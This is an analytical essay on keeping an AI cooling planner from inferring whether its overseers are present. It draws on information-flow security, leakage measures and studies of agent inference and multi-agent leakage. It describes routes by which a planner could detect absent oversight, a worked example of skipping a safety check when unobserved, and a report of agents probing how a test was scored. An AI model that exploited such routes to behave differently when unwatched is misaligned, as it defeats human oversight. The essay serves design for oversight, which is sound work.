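The first task was a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent observes whether the treasure is up or down at the far end. It then walks along a 50-step corridor without receiving this information again, and has to turn toward the treasure at the junction. The researchers tried five types of recurrent network and trained each four times.

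The mutual information rose during training and peaked at around 6.5 bits. The maximum possible was 6.67 bits, because the agent could be in any of 51 positions in either of two mazes, and log₂ 102 = 6.67. Agents with more mutual information tended to have higher returns (correlation 0.82), and no agent with less than 5 bits achieved the highest return.

Most of these bits are about the agent's position. Knowing its position perfectly would account for log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits, so an agent could pass the 5-bit mark after forgetting where the treasure was. At 6.5 bits, at least 0.8 bits must concern the treasure, but the agent only had to remember something it had once observed.

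A second task, Varying Mountain Hike, required inference. The agent walks on a mountain and receives only a noisy reading of its altitude. It can move forward, backward, left or right relative to its starting orientation, which varies from run to run. This orientation stays fixed for the whole run, like S in the cooling example, and the agent can infer it only from how its altitude changes after each move.

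Because this task has infinitely many possible states, Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the correct belief with many sampled states. Returns rose sharply as the mutual information between memory and belief increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. These figures cover both the agent's position and its orientation, so they don't show how much information the memory held about orientation alone.

The researchers then added as many as four variables that had nothing to do with the task. Each one drifted at random, and the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step. As training went on, the agent's memory held more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. These changes continued long after the agent had found the best policy.

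The information about irrelevant variables did not fall to zero. In the maze with four irrelevant variables, the memory still contained more information about them than about the relevant ones, because four drifting quantities have much more entropy than a position in a maze. A tester could therefore find a variable in an agent's memory even if the agent doesn't need it for the task.

Lambrechts and colleagues made most of their measurements on histories that the agent produced by following its own policy. When they made it act partly or entirely at random, the mutual information still rose during training, but was lower the more actions were random. The network's learned way of processing histories therefore also worked on histories produced by other behaviour, but less well.

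High mutual information doesn't mean that the memory stores a list of probabilities. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) proposes a complementary account based on the co-state, a quantity from control theory that roughly measures how much future costs would change if the current state were slightly different. A memory organised around the co-state could depend on a hidden variable without representing the probability of each of its values.

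### More capable planners

The agents in these experiments were small. Han and colleagues' recurrent agents had between 1 and 3 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. If such a small network can recover a variable from a history, that history contains the information, and a more capable planner with the same history could recover at least as much. A small network's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is missing. The position-only Ant became nearly seven times as successful when Ni and colleagues changed only the learning algorithm, so better methods could overturn other poor results.

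The hidden variables in these experiments were also useful to the agent. Velocity helps a robot stay upright, and the location of the treasure determines the reward. Whether the control room is staffed may make little difference to the best cooling policy, in which case training would put less pressure on the planner to infer it. Lambrechts and colleagues found that information about irrelevant variables declined, which gives some support to this, but only for small networks that learned a single task.

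The robots had to discover the relationship between positions and velocities through trial and error, but a planner built on a language model might already have learned from its training text that people warm a room and that office staff tend to arrive in the morning. It could then infer from its first day of readings that the room was staffed, without ever having been rewarded for doing so. None of these experiments tested a planner with such background knowledge.

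A more capable agent still cannot add information to a given history. In the POBAX version of Battleship, the agent fires at a 10 × 10 grid and learns only whether each shot hit a ship. Even if it remembers every shot perfectly, the remaining ships could be in many different positions. But a better player can choose shots that reveal more. Similarly, a more capable cooling planner could choose chiller settings that produced a more informative history than any the designer had tested.

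## Stating what an information limit must guarantee

A planner can choose the actions that reveal the most about the hidden variable, so a designer needs a limit that holds whatever the planner does. To state that limit, the designer has to decide which variable to hide, when to hide it, from whose combined memory, and against which policies.

### Which variable, when and from whom

The protected variable should be the fact that would lead the planner to misbehave if the planner knew it. In the cooling example, the designer is worried about whether staff can override the planner, and S (whether the control room is staffed) is a proxy for that. If staff can also override the planner from a laptop at home, hiding S protects the wrong fact.

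Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016), in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, make a similar point with phone banking. Some banks accept a mother's maiden name as proof of identity. A customer who publishes that name on her blog could lose her savings, while publishing her grandmother's maiden name is probably harmless, although both are just family names. Jamroga and Tabatabaei propose judging a leak by the harm it enables. A designer who followed this proposal could ignore harmless leaks, but would need to know in advance every harm that matters, which a limit on S itself doesn't require.

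Timing is simple in the cooling example because S stays fixed for the day. If staff came and went, the designer would have to decide whether the planner should be allowed at noon to learn that the room was staffed at nine or to predict that someone will arrive at three.

The designer also has to decide how much history the limit covers. A new coin toss sets S each morning, so yesterday's readings contain no information about today's value. But if the protected fact were whether the company had closed the control room for the month, each day's readings could add evidence about it, and the limit would have to cover the whole month.

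Copies of the planner that share records need a single limit on their combined history. Suppose one copy received the first temperature reading in the two-reading example and another received the second. Neither copy alone could infer S, but together they could infer it with certainty. In *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong cautiously assume that all users without clearance may pool their knowledge.

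Background knowledge can have the same effect as a second copy. In that example, a planner could also infer S if it received only the second reading but already knew the first from a weather archive. The history must therefore include whatever the planner knew before the first step, such as its instructions and what it learned in training.

### The exact condition

For a variable that stays fixed throughout an episode, the exact condition is that

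Pr(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, S = s) is the same for every possible value s

at every reachable history hₜ and for every action aₜ available to the planner. A history is reachable if some policy could produce it under some value of S. The first observation must also have the same probability under every value, Pr(o₀ | S = s).

This condition gives each history the same probability for every value of S, whatever the policy. That probability is a product of policy factors, which never contain S, and observation factors, which the condition makes the same for every value of S.

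The reverse is also true. If the condition fails, there is an earliest history and action at which it fails. Some policy reaches that history and takes that action, and the next observation is then more likely for one value of S than for another. A limit that holds for all policies is therefore equivalent to the exact condition.

In principle, a designer could check the condition with a single exploratory policy that gives every available action a nonzero probability at every step. If each history had exactly the same probability under every value of S, dividing out the policy's own probabilities would show that the condition holds exactly. But a planner with ten possible commands has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 commands, too many for any set of recordings to cover.

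A policy that makes random choices can't extract more information than the best deterministic policy. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) proves this for a broad class of leakage measures. Following a random policy is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random in advance and then following it, and an average over deterministic policies can't exceed the largest value among them.

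The condition has a close precedent from 1990 in computer security. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, divides a system into secret "high-level" objects and "low-level" objects that ordinary users can read. He first requires the current low-level values to be independent of the previous high-level values. He then notices that a user might still learn something by considering two successive low-level values together, which is how the two temperature readings reveal S. His final version, the Flow Model, therefore takes the whole past into account:

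p(Lₜ | past H, past L) = p(Lₜ | past L)

Here L stands for the low-level values and H for the high-level ones. In the cooling example, L corresponds to what the planner observes and H corresponds to S.

McLean warns that a statistical condition can be too strict, because two things can be correlated without either causing the other. He counts a breach only when secret values influence what low-level users can read. A designer who wants the planner not to know S needs the stricter statistical condition. If staff tend to stay at home on very hot days, the outdoor temperature gives the planner evidence about S, even though staffing has no effect on the weather.

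The planner can also influence the protected variable. If staff could leave during the day, a planner that overheated the control room could predict that they would go, even with no sensor in the room. The Flow Model permits this because the information flows from low to high, and directed information can measure the flow in each direction separately. But if the designer wants the planner never to know whether the room is staffed, limiting its observations won't prevent this prediction.

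### An action that reveals S only when the planner takes it

Suppose the designer has separated the control room from the rest of the building so that no temperature, meter reading or equipment status depends on S. The planner can still use an old command that asks the control room for permission to run the chillers above their normal limit. Someone replies if the room is staffed, and the request times out if it is empty.

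The planner's current policy never uses this command. A designer who recorded the planner's histories for a year would find no systematic difference between staffed and empty days, and would correctly conclude that the mutual information between S and the history is zero under that policy. But the exact condition fails at every step where the planner could send the command, because sending it would bring a reply with probability 1 if the room is staffed and 0 if it is empty.

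A policy that sent one request each morning would learn the full bit. Even a planner that sent the request only by accident, with a probability of 0.1% at each five-minute decision, would send at least one on 25% of days and learn 0.25 bits a day on average. Retraining or a change in energy prices could lead the planner to start using the command without anyone intending it to learn S.

Deleting the command from the interface would restore the condition, because the condition covers only actions the planner can take. Telling the planner not to use the command would not be enough, because the limit would then depend on the planner following that instruction.

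### Noninterference and nondeducibility

Security researchers have defined several weaker or narrower guarantees. They usually call the users who hold the secret High and the users who must not learn it Low. In the cooling example, the staff are High and the planner is Low.

Noninterference, introduced by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, is among the best known such guarantees. SRI, where the theory originated, describes it as requiring that nothing one part of a system does can influence what another part later observes. Jamroga and Tabatabaei give the formal test, calling the first part High and the second Low. For any sequence of actions by all users, Low must observe exactly the same thing when the system is run again without the High actions.

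The original definition of noninterference assumes that a system's inputs completely determine its outputs. Every probability is then 0 or 1, and if S enters the system as a High input, noninterference guarantees the exact condition.

Noninterference protects only inputs. McLean gives the example of a program that generates secret cryptographic keys from numbers supplied by Low users. The program has no High inputs, so it could show every key to Low users and still satisfy noninterference. Similarly, if scheduling software decided each morning whether to staff the control room, the designer would have to model that decision as a High input before noninterference could protect it.

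Nondeducibility, which McLean attributes to Sutherland, also covers systems with random behaviour, but it requires much less. Every value of S that was possible at the start must remain possible after any history:

if Pr(S = s) > 0 and Pr(hₜ) > 0, then Pr(S = s | hₜ) > 0

In *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden (2014) express the same idea in terms of knowledge by requiring that Low always consider every High state possible. This rules out certainty but permits very high confidence. Suppose a vent sensor reads "open" 99% of the time when the control room is staffed and 1% of the time when it is empty. A single "open" reading raises the planner's belief that the room is staffed from 0.5 to 0.99, and a second, independent one raises it to 0.9999. The belief never reaches 1, so nondeducibility still holds.

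Definitions based on what is possible have another weakness, which *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2021) illustrates with a scheduler. The scheduler has to pass each secret number to one of two programs, but one leaks odd numbers and the other leaks even numbers. For any sequence of numbers, some sequence of choices would avoid every leak, so the system satisfies a common version of noninterference for systems that make choices. But a real scheduler has to choose before it knows the next number. A scheduler that tossed a coin would leak half the numbers on average. Beutner and Finkbeiner therefore require a strategy that avoids leaks without knowing future inputs.

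### Staff who react to what they observe

Wittbold and Johnson found that a system can hide every High input and still let a High user send messages to a Low user. O'Neill and colleagues retell their example as a short program, which repeats four steps:

1. It picks a bit x, 0 or 1, that the Low user cannot predict.
2. It shows x to the High user.
3. It receives a bit y from the High user.
4. It sends x XOR y to the Low user.

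The Low user doesn't know x, so either value of y could have produced the output. But a High user who wants to send a bit z can enter z XOR x. The two copies of x cancel, so the program outputs z.

Wittbold and Johnson's solution was nondeducibility on strategies, where a strategy is a rule for choosing High inputs from what the High user has observed. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) formalises this as the requirement that the set of histories Low could observe is the same for every High strategy. It shows that when both sides share a clock, as the staff and the cooling planner do, this requirement is strictly stronger than protecting High inputs.

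In the security literature, the sender is often a Trojan horse, malicious software on the High side that tries to pass secrets out. In a building, people who want to be comfortable could have a similar effect. Suppose the planner receives only the second of the two temperature readings, and adjusting the vents turns a warm building cool or a cool one warm. If staff adjusted the vents without regard to the temperature, the second reading would still be warm half the time and reveal nothing about S.

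Real staff would probably adjust the vents only when the building was warm. The second reading would then always be cool on staffed days and would still be warm on half of the empty days. A warm reading would prove that the control room was empty, and a cool one would raise the probability that it was staffed from 0.5 to 0.67. On average, the reading would give the planner 0.31 bits of information about S.

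A designer's model of the building therefore includes assumptions about how people behave. In the exact condition, those assumptions are part of the transition function T, so a change in the staff's habits could break a limit that previously held. It would be safer to require the condition to hold under every strategy the staff might follow. Clark and Hunt show in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that considering fixed sequences of inputs is enough when the program involves no chance, but this result doesn't cover a building with changing weather and noisy sensors.

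### Kinds of opacity

Control engineers use a related guarantee called opacity. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, describes it as the requirement that an observer can never know for sure that a system is, was or will be in a secret state. The observer keeps a list of all the states consistent with what it has observed. Opacity fails if every state on the list is secret. The kinds of opacity differ in the time that the list describes:

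| Kind of opacity | What the planner must never know for sure, if staff come and go |
|---|---|
| Current-state | The control room is staffed now |
| Initial-state | The room was staffed at the start |
| K-step | The room was staffed at a particular time within the last K steps |
| Infinite-step | The room was staffed at a particular time, however long ago |
| Pre-opacity | Someone will be in the room a certain number of steps from now |

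Suppose the planner receives a door log that shows, an hour late, when someone was in the room. Current-state opacity can still hold, because that person may have left since. With five-minute steps, K-step opacity fails for any K of 12 or more. If S is fixed for the day, current-state opacity fails too, because learning that the room was staffed at any time that day also shows that it is staffed now.

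Opacity protects only the states that the designer labels secret. If only the states where the room is staffed are labelled secret, the planner may still become certain that the room is empty. To protect both values of S, the designer has to require opacity twice, once for each value.

The standard definition of opacity also ignores probabilities. If the planner assigns a 99% chance to the room being staffed, one possible state with an empty room is enough to preserve opacity. But a planner could act on 99% confidence much as it would on certainty. Opacity is attractive when certainty is the only concern, because established algorithms can check it.

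Opacity research usually assumes a passive observer, whereas a planner can act to obtain information. Yin distinguishes cases by whether the observer knows about the mechanism enforcing opacity. Suppose a filter changes some readings so that staffed days look like empty ones. To fool a planner that doesn't know about the filter, the altered readings only have to match those from some empty day in the original building, but if the planner does know, they have to match readings that an empty day could still produce with the filter in place. A designer should assume that the planner knows, since it may have read the documentation or worked it out from experience.

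### Average and worst-case leakage

Meeting the exact condition may be impractical, so designers often measure how far a system falls short of it. Mutual information averages over all histories, so it can be small even when rare leaks are severe. Suppose an error message fully reveals S, which carries 1 bit, on 1% of days and the planner learns nothing on the others. The average is 0.01 × 1 bit = 0.01 bits. If the leaks occur independently from day to day, the chance of at least one in any 100-day period is 63%.

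Mestel describes a similar example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which a system leaks its whole secret one-eighth of the time. If the secret is a cryptographic key, an attacker gets the entire key in one attempt out of eight. Yet the system seems largely secure, because on average seven-eighths of the uncertainty about the secret remains.

Smith proposed measuring min-entropy leakage instead, which compares an attacker's average chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try before and after the observation:

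log₂ (chance after / chance before)

This is still an average, and for a secret with only two values it can make the rare disclosure look small. The planner guesses S correctly 50% of the time before seeing the history. The possibility of an error message raises that to 50.5%, averaged over all histories, so the min-entropy leakage is only 0.014 bits.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, therefore measure each outcome separately. For a history h, their measure is

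log₂ maxₛ [Pr(S = s | h) / Pr(S = s)]

The ratio is how many times more probable a value has become, and the measure uses the largest ratio. The table below compares the error message with two other leaks, in which every day's history changes the planner's belief by the same amount. The planner starts each day with a belief of 0.5 that the room is staffed.

| What the history reveals | Nondeducibility | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Largest pointwise leakage |
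|---|---|---|---|---|
| S for certain on 1% of days, otherwise nothing | Fails | 0.01 bits | 0.014 bits | 1 bit |
| Belief becomes 0.56 or 0.44 every day | Holds | 0.01 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Belief becomes 0.99 or 0.01 every day | Holds | 0.92 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |

The error message and the slight daily shift have the same mutual information, but only the error message ever makes the planner certain. The daily jump to 99% confidence satisfies nondeducibility and the error message does not, although the jump reveals about 90 times as much information on average. None of the three meets the exact condition, under which every numerical column would be zero.

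Another common measure, maximal leakage, is the min-entropy leakage under whichever prior makes it largest. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) shows that keeping maximal leakage small is stricter than keeping mutual information small. But maximal leakage is still an average over outcomes. Saeidian and colleagues compare two ways of reporting a secret with three equally likely values, both with a maximal leakage of 1 bit. One reveals the secret completely a sixth of the time, while the other never raises the probability of any value above two-thirds.

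A designer can use pointwise leakage to set a limit on every history, or on all but a small fraction δ of them. The second may be enough if full disclosure on one day in a thousand would be acceptable. But Saeidian and colleagues show that further processing of the output can break the second guarantee. Mixing the rare revealing outcomes with ordinary ones can produce a larger group that still exceeds the limit, which raises the fraction of exceptions above δ. They propose a stricter variant that prevents this.

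### The prior that remains

Even a perfect limit leaves the planner with its prior, the probability it assigned to each value of S before the first observation. Suppose the control room is staffed on 95% of days and the planner's prior matches that rate. If the exact condition holds, the probability it assigns to "staffed" stays at 0.95 all day. The planner can still guess "staffed" every day and be right 95% of the time.

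If an attacker can guess a secret from prior knowledge alone, leakage measures don't count that as a leak. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) describes a growing consensus that leakage should compare uncertainty about a secret before and after an observation. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) adds that the more probable the most likely value is, the more often an attacker will guess it correctly, however well the system disguises it.

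The prior also affects how serious a leak appears. If the room is staffed on 95% of days, a message that it is staffed has a pointwise leakage of only 0.07 bits, while a message that it is empty has 4.3 bits. Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when the planner's belief changes substantially. Suppose a sensor reports correctly 85% of the time whether the room is staffed. After it reports "empty", the planner's belief that the room is staffed falls from 0.95 to 0.77. "Staffed" is still the best guess, so the planner's success rate stays at 95% and the min-entropy leakage is zero. But the planner might act differently at 0.77 than at 0.95.

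The exact condition guarantees that the planner cannot behave differently depending on S. Its actions depend only on its history, and each history is equally likely under either value of S, so each course of action is as likely on staffed days as on empty ones. If S has no other effect on how the planner behaves, staff in the control room will see a representative sample of its behaviour.

The planner can still choose a single course of action based on how likely each value of S is. Suppose it gains 1 unit of reward by skipping a safety check when the room is empty and loses 10 if staff are there to notice. If it knew S, it would skip the check whenever the room was empty. If it knows only that the room is staffed on 95% of days, skipping the check has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 10 = −9.45, so it performs the check every day. If the room is staffed on only 5% of days, the expected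 value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so it skips the check every day, even when staff are there.

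## Finding every route by which the variable reaches the planner

The exact condition applies to everything that reaches the planner, including the replies it would get to commands it has never sent. A designer needs a list of these inputs and the ways S could affect each one to meet the condition or to measure how far a system falls short of it.

### An inventory for the cooling planner

A designer could begin with S and ask what staffing changes in the building, but the list could easily end with the effects that came to mind first. Starting from the planner is safer, because engineers can read its inputs off the software. They include every field of every message, every status code, the menu of commands and whatever the memory holds before the first step. The designer then asks four questions about each item:

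- Does staffing affect the item, directly or through other causes?
- Does anything else, such as a public holiday, affect both the item and staffing?
- Does staffing affect whether, when or how often the item arrives?
- Could the planner bring about any of these effects by acting differently?

These questions are about causes rather than correlations, so they also help find information that only a combination of readings carries. In the two-reading example, the second reading is uncorrelated with S, but the answer to the first question is still yes because staff move the vents. If every answer is no for every item, the whole history is independent of S. A yes marks a possible leak, whose size the designer still has to determine.

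The third question covers whether the planner runs at all. Suppose operators switch it on only when the control room is staffed or the weather is hot. If it is running on a cool day, the room must be staffed.

In the cooling example, the answer to the second question is always no, because a coin toss sets S. A real rota would depend on holidays, illness and workload, so a planner with a calendar would have some evidence about S before its first temperature reading.

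An inventory for the cooling planner might look like this:

| What reaches the planner | How staffing could affect it |
|---|---|
| Other sensors | People add heat and moisture, and they switch on lights |
| The building's response to cooling | The control room warms faster when the chillers slow down |
| Reward | The penalty for warm rooms may count only occupied ones |
| Refused or missing commands | The interface may lock the control room's vents while staff are inside |
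| Timing | A person takes longer to approve a request than software does |
| Notes from earlier days | They may record what the readings looked like on a staffed day |
| Messages from other agents | The lift software may mention traffic to that floor |
| Results of the planner's own experiments | Staff may react when the planner lets a room get warm |

A planner built on a large language model has more inputs to list. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, sort the data that such agents handle into six kinds: databases, files, searchable document collections, external tools, the agent's own memory and messages between agents. Their survey is about what agents reveal to others, but agents also receive facts from the same places. It also covers by-products that a designer could overlook, such as an error message that can reveal how a database is organised even when the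 query returns no data.

### Routes that are easy to miss

Holding one reading steady can move the information into another. Suppose the staff and their screens give off 500 W of heat, and the control room's air and furniture absorb 1 MJ for each degree they warm. If the planner stopped cooling the room for an hour, the room would warm by 1.8 °C more on a staffed day, ignoring heat lost through the walls. If the chillers keep the temperature constant instead, they have to remove the extra 500 W. At three units of heat removed per unit of electricity, they would draw about 167 W more. The temperature readings would then be the same on staffed and empty days, but the electricity meter readings and the energy part of the reward would differ.

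In a large building, 167 W is a small difference. Suppose the planner predicts the building's other electricity use with errors that have a standard deviation of 2 kW and are independent across five-minute readings. It could guess S correctly about 52% of the time from one reading, and about 76% of the time from the average of a full day's 288 readings.

Even after checking every sensor, the designer needs to check the rewards, since past rewards helped some of the masked robots described earlier. The cooling planner's reward combines many quantities into one number. If it penalizes warmth only in occupied rooms, blanking the control room's thermometer would not be enough, because the planner could let that room get warm and observe whether its reward fell, which would suggest that someone was there.

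Refusals can reveal S too. Suppose the interface always refuses to open the control room's vents fully when staff are inside, and also refuses on 20% of empty days because of maintenance. A refusal raises the planner's belief that the room is staffed from 0.5 to 0.83, and an acceptance lowers it to 0. If the interface greys out unavailable commands, the planner learns the same thing without sending any. A filter added to protect S causes the same problem if it blocks messages only on staffed days.

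Even if the designer gives every request the same reply, the timing of the reply might still vary with S. If software approves requests within a second on empty days and a person takes 40 seconds on staffed days, the planner can infer S from the delay.

The planner can also use notes from earlier days to learn how to interpret today's readings, even though each morning's coin toss makes yesterday's S useless for predicting today's. Suppose a meter reads high or low depending on staffing, and the planner considers it equally likely that "high" means staffed or empty. The reading then leaves its belief at 0.5. If a monthly report later shows that the room was staffed on the 3rd, and the planner's notes show that the meter read high that day, the planner can infer that "high" means staffed. From then on, every reading reveals S. Retraining the planner on old records could have the same effect.

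Lahjouji and Colaco note that data an agent writes to memory in one session can resurface in another, and that no control they surveyed yet meets the obligation to delete or revoke it. The inventory should therefore list old reports and notes as well as live data.

The planner can use any of these routes in its own experiments, and it may have reasons to look for information about how people check its work. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents in an internal OpenAI test had tried to learn how the test was scored, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

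### Harmless answers that combine

Checking messages from other agents one at a time can miss information that they reveal in combination. Suppose the door system reports to the planner that badge 17 has entered the fourth floor, and the personnel system reports that badge 17 belongs to a control-room operator. Neither message mentions whether the control room is staffed, but the planner can infer from both that it probably is.

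Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested language models on 119 scenarios of this kind. Several "defender" agents each hold a different table. In one scenario, the tables match customer numbers to names, customer numbers to purchases, and products to health conditions in insurance claims. A questioner who combines all three can infer something no single table shows, that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for heart trouble. Other combinations lead only to harmless conclusions, so the researchers could also measure how often a defence interfered with legitimate work.

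They gave the questioner, a model called Qwen3-32B, a correct plan for collecting the pieces. This approximates an upper limit on leakage, because the questioner never fails for lack of a plan. They compared several defences:

- **Own table only:** the defender reasons step by step about its own data.
- **List and history:** it also receives a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions.
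- **Theory of mind:** it also estimates what the questioner already knows and is trying to find out.
- **Self-voting:** one defender makes the decision several times and refuses if any of its votes is to refuse.
- **Joint voting:** the defenders share their records of questions and answers, and any one of them can block a reply.

Each cell below gives the percentage of sensitive inferences that failed, then the percentage of harmless inferences that succeeded; higher is better for both.

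| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own table only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| List and history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Joint voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

In the top row, where Qwen3-32B defended only its own table, 31.1% of sensitive inferences failed and 68.9% succeeded, the same success rate as for harmless ones. The two rates also match for Gemini-2.5-pro. These defenders probably weren't protecting anything, and the questioner failed about a third of the time for other reasons.

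The list and history made a large difference only for GPT-5, perhaps because the weaker models did not work out what the earlier answers implied. Theory of mind protected the sensitive facts well but blocked more harmless work. Joint voting kept more of the harmless work than either theory of mind or self-voting. It also beat self-voting on the average of the two figures for all three models, but by less than four points. Its benefit may therefore come more from giving the system several chances to refuse than from sharing records.

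These defences try to recognise dangerous questions. A cooling planner that asked about badges for an innocent reason would receive the same information about S as one trying to find out. The scores also measure only whether the questioner's final answer was right, so they would miss a message that raised a planner's belief from 0.5 to 0.7. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses information theory and likewise finds that individually safe outputs can together reveal a sensitive attribute.

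### Why another study found no build-up

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) found little sign that disclosure builds up over a conversation. It used 485 tasks in business, finance, healthcare and law from *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark that records seven channels, including messages between agents, tool calls and shared memory. *AgentLeak* had already shown that auditing only final outputs misses many leaks in the internal channels.

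Ogundoyin and Ikram ran each task twice with different values of the protected fact, for up to 20 turns. A script determined the purpose of every turn after the first, such as handing over work or asking for confirmation. The table shows when the agents first disclosed the protected value in their messages, logs and outputs:

| Turns | First-time disclosures | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
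| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 6.9 |

About 60% of the 311 disclosures came in turns 2 and 3, and the researchers found no evidence of sustained accumulation. New disclosures continued at a low rate, slightly higher in the last ten turns than in the five before. The early peak may partly reflect when the script asked for confirmation, since the value was disclosed in 26% of the turns that did so and in less than 3% of turns of every other kind.

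The researchers also looked for cases where an observer could work out the value even though no agent had stated it. A language model checked 2,954 single channels, 3,195 pairs of channels and 172,949 pairs of agents. It flagged 550 possible cases, which the researchers checked by hand and rejected.

This is consistent with the results of Patil and colleagues, who built every scenario so that the pieces would reveal the secret and then told the questioner how to collect them. Ogundoyin and Ikram used workplace tasks in which the necessary pieces may never have existed. An account number, for example, can't be inferred from the conversation around it, however long the conversation is. Most of their turns were routine work, and they tested reconstruction by an observer who could not ask questions. In their 311 disclosures, an agent gave the value away directly, which can happen as soon as the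 task requires it, whereas an observer can't infer the value until the last necessary piece has appeared.

They also combined the records of at most two agents or two channels at a time. As the three-input example showed, three pieces can determine a fact even if no two of them reveal anything about it. The 172,949 pairs came from only 485 tasks, so they are far from independent tests.

S is easier to infer than an account number because it has only two possible values, and staffing affects many things that other agents might mention. The scenarios with split secrets are therefore the better guide to what a determined planner could infer about S. The workplace tasks suggest that a designer should first search for messages that state S outright, especially replies to requests for confirmation, and then examine how the remaining messages combine.

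Ogundoyin and Ikram also varied how the agents were connected. At least one unauthorised disclosure occurred in 61% to 63% of tasks, whatever the arrangement. In groups of four to ten agents, the value reached an agent outside the original pair in 34% to 52% of tasks. The inventory therefore has to include agents that can reach the planner only through others. It also has to be repeated whenever the software connecting the agents changes, because leakage ranged from 0.3% to 43% across eight frameworks running the same tasks with the same model.

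The protected value could also affect how agents behave without anyone disclosing it. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions of a task using features such as the number of tool calls. It was right 56.6% of the time after five turns and 50% after twenty. However, the researchers always generated the same version first, so the order could explain the small difference at turn five.

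### What the planner learned in training

Some of a planner's information comes from its training data. Deleting a fact from that data can fail to hide it, because other documents may together imply it. Masking an observation can fail for the same reason.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can make such inferences. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, labeled "City 50337". One distance places the unnamed city on a circle around the known one, and distances to three suitably placed cities generally leave a single point. Each training document contained at most a small part of the evidence, and none gave the city's real name.

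They did this for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 training examples each. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that nearby places wouldn't reveal the answer, and the distances included some random error. The researchers then asked the model to name each city, without showing it any of the distances again or letting it reason in writing. On average, it gave the right name 56% of the time, and GPT-4 did better. The model could also answer questions about the country and the local food, so it had connected the city with other things it knew.

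A second experiment tested whether models that learned from the results of individual coin tosses could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Distinguishing the two with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models' answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they gave to different answers still identified the right coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

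The models could define simple mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complicated ones. When the examples came from an unlabelled mixture of two functions, the models did poorly, though better than chance. Results also varied considerably between training runs and with the wording of the question. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of that time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences required in situations that matter for safety.

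They repeated one of their tasks with an open model, Llama 3, and got similar results. Later studies have mostly tested related abilities. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, then showed it examples of one chatbot's behaviour and asked GPT-4o for its own name. GPT-4o often identified Pangolin, which always answers in German, but mostly failed to name the other two. For Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with a vowel, it gave the right name less often after seeing the examples than before. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

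This experiment is closer to the cooling planner's situation, because the model had to combine something from its training with something it observed. The training data certainly includes the fact that people warm a room, but it can't include today's value of S.

Other work shows that models can also draw conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to choose risky options could report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts another of that group's results, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act more generally as if it were from the 19th century. These models generalised from their training, but they didn't have to piece together a fact that someone had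 removed.

The evidence therefore shows that the inference is possible, but not how reliably a current model could recover a carefully removed fact. Most of the evidence comes from models that are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about newer ones. The test also did not let models write out their reasoning. A planner that can do so could look up the distances and calculate the city's position directly.

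### What the planner can work out by thinking

A planner can also learn by calculating. Researchers use the term "logical information" for information that follows from what the planner already has but takes computation to reach.

Suppose software replaces the daily coin toss that decides whether to staff the control room. It puts the date and a secret number, called a seed, into a published formula that outputs 0 or 1. The planner has the formula and old reports showing which of the last 200 days were staffed. A wrong seed would match each of those days half the time, so almost certainly only the correct seed matches all 200.

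If the seed has 20 binary digits, it has about a million possible values. A computer that checks a million per second would find the right one within about a second, and the planner could then calculate S for every future day. If the seed has 128 binary digits, checking every value at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

The history carries almost the full bit of mutual information with S in both cases, because the old reports and the formula determine S. Mutual information measures what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could conclude. With the longer seed, the only reason the planner doesn't know S is that the calculation is too long, and changing its sensors would not affect that.

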